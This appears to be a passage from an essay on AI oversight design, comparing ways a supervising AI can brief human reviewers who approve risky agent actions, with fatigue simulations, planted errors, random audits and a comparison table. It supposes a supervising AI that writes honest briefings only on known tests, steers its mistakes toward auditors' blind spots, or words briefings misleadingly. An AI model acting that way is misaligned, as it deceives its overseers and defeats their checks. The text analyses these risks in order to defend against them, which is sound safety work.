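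In Turan's simulation, a single reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests received all 125 actions and missed 57% of the dangerous ones. Under the same assumptions, rotating five reviewers so that each received 25 actions would result in no misses, and the company wouldn't need to estimate how tired anyone was. However, it would need five reviewers, and real people miss many dangerous commands even when they are fresh.

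A company can also use planted errors without keeping a permanent record of who missed them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The company could apply the same rule to everyone and then delete the result. A separate program should plant the errors, because a supervising AI that knew which requests were tests could write honest briefings for those and selective ones for the rest.

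Some measures change the work itself. Reviewers can record their opinion before they see the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence their first judgement. The company can also avoid asking people to approve actions they would benefit from. If the reviewer has no stake in tonight's release, the supervising AI has less need to estimate how badly she wants it.

Random audits are the best way to check the supervising AI itself, provided that it has no data on the auditors. Suppose again that an AI makes 20 mistakes a month. If it had learned to make all 20 with packages, an auditor who catches 80% of database mistakes and 20% of package mistakes would find only four. If the company instead picks an auditor after the month ends, from a group in which half are good at databases and half are good at packages, the auditor will find ten mistakes on average, however the AI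 divides them between the two.

This works only if the auditors have different blind spots, which engineers with similar training may not.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are rough judgements. The last three columns show how much of each risk remains.

| Design | Choosing whom to ask | Noticing fatigue | Correcting a false belief | Tailored manipulation | Predictable audits | Surveillance |
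|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical subjects only | No | No | No | Low | Low | Low |
| Behaviorist, with track records allowed | Yes | No | No | Low, if the limit holds | High if reviewers also audit | Medium |
| Hidden information about people | No | No | No | Medium, because information leaks | Medium | Low |
| Individual track records | Yes | No | No | Medium | High if reviewers also audit | Medium |
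| State model, deleted after each shift | For that shift | Yes | No | Medium, through timing | Low | Low, if assignment logs are protected |
| Belief model, deleted after each case | No | No | Yes | High within the case | Low | Low |
| Separate program that gives a score | Yes | Yes | No | Low, if it can't score drafts | Medium | Medium |
| Breaks, rotation, planted errors and outside audits | By fixed rules | By fixed rules | No | Low | Low | Low |

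No single design does all three tasks, but the company can combine several. When an agent proposes to delete the old backups, a technical program that doesn't model people first checks the second set. It puts the result at the top of the briefing, and the supervising AI can't remove it. The separate program then reports that the reviewer has handled 50 requests today and that the supervising AI should also ask a second engineer.

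The supervising AI can see that the reviewer last read about the backups before the failed check, so it points out what has changed. Both engineers record their opinions before they see its recommendation, and either can stop the deletion by refusing. Afterwards, the company deletes the estimates of what the engineers believed and keeps the command, the briefing and their answers. An outside auditor may later read these records as part of a random sample.

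The supervising AI could still word its part of the briefing misleadingly, because a language model has learned enough about people in general to do so without any data on these two engineers. But it couldn't hide the failed check, and it would have no information on which of them tends to give way to senior colleagues.
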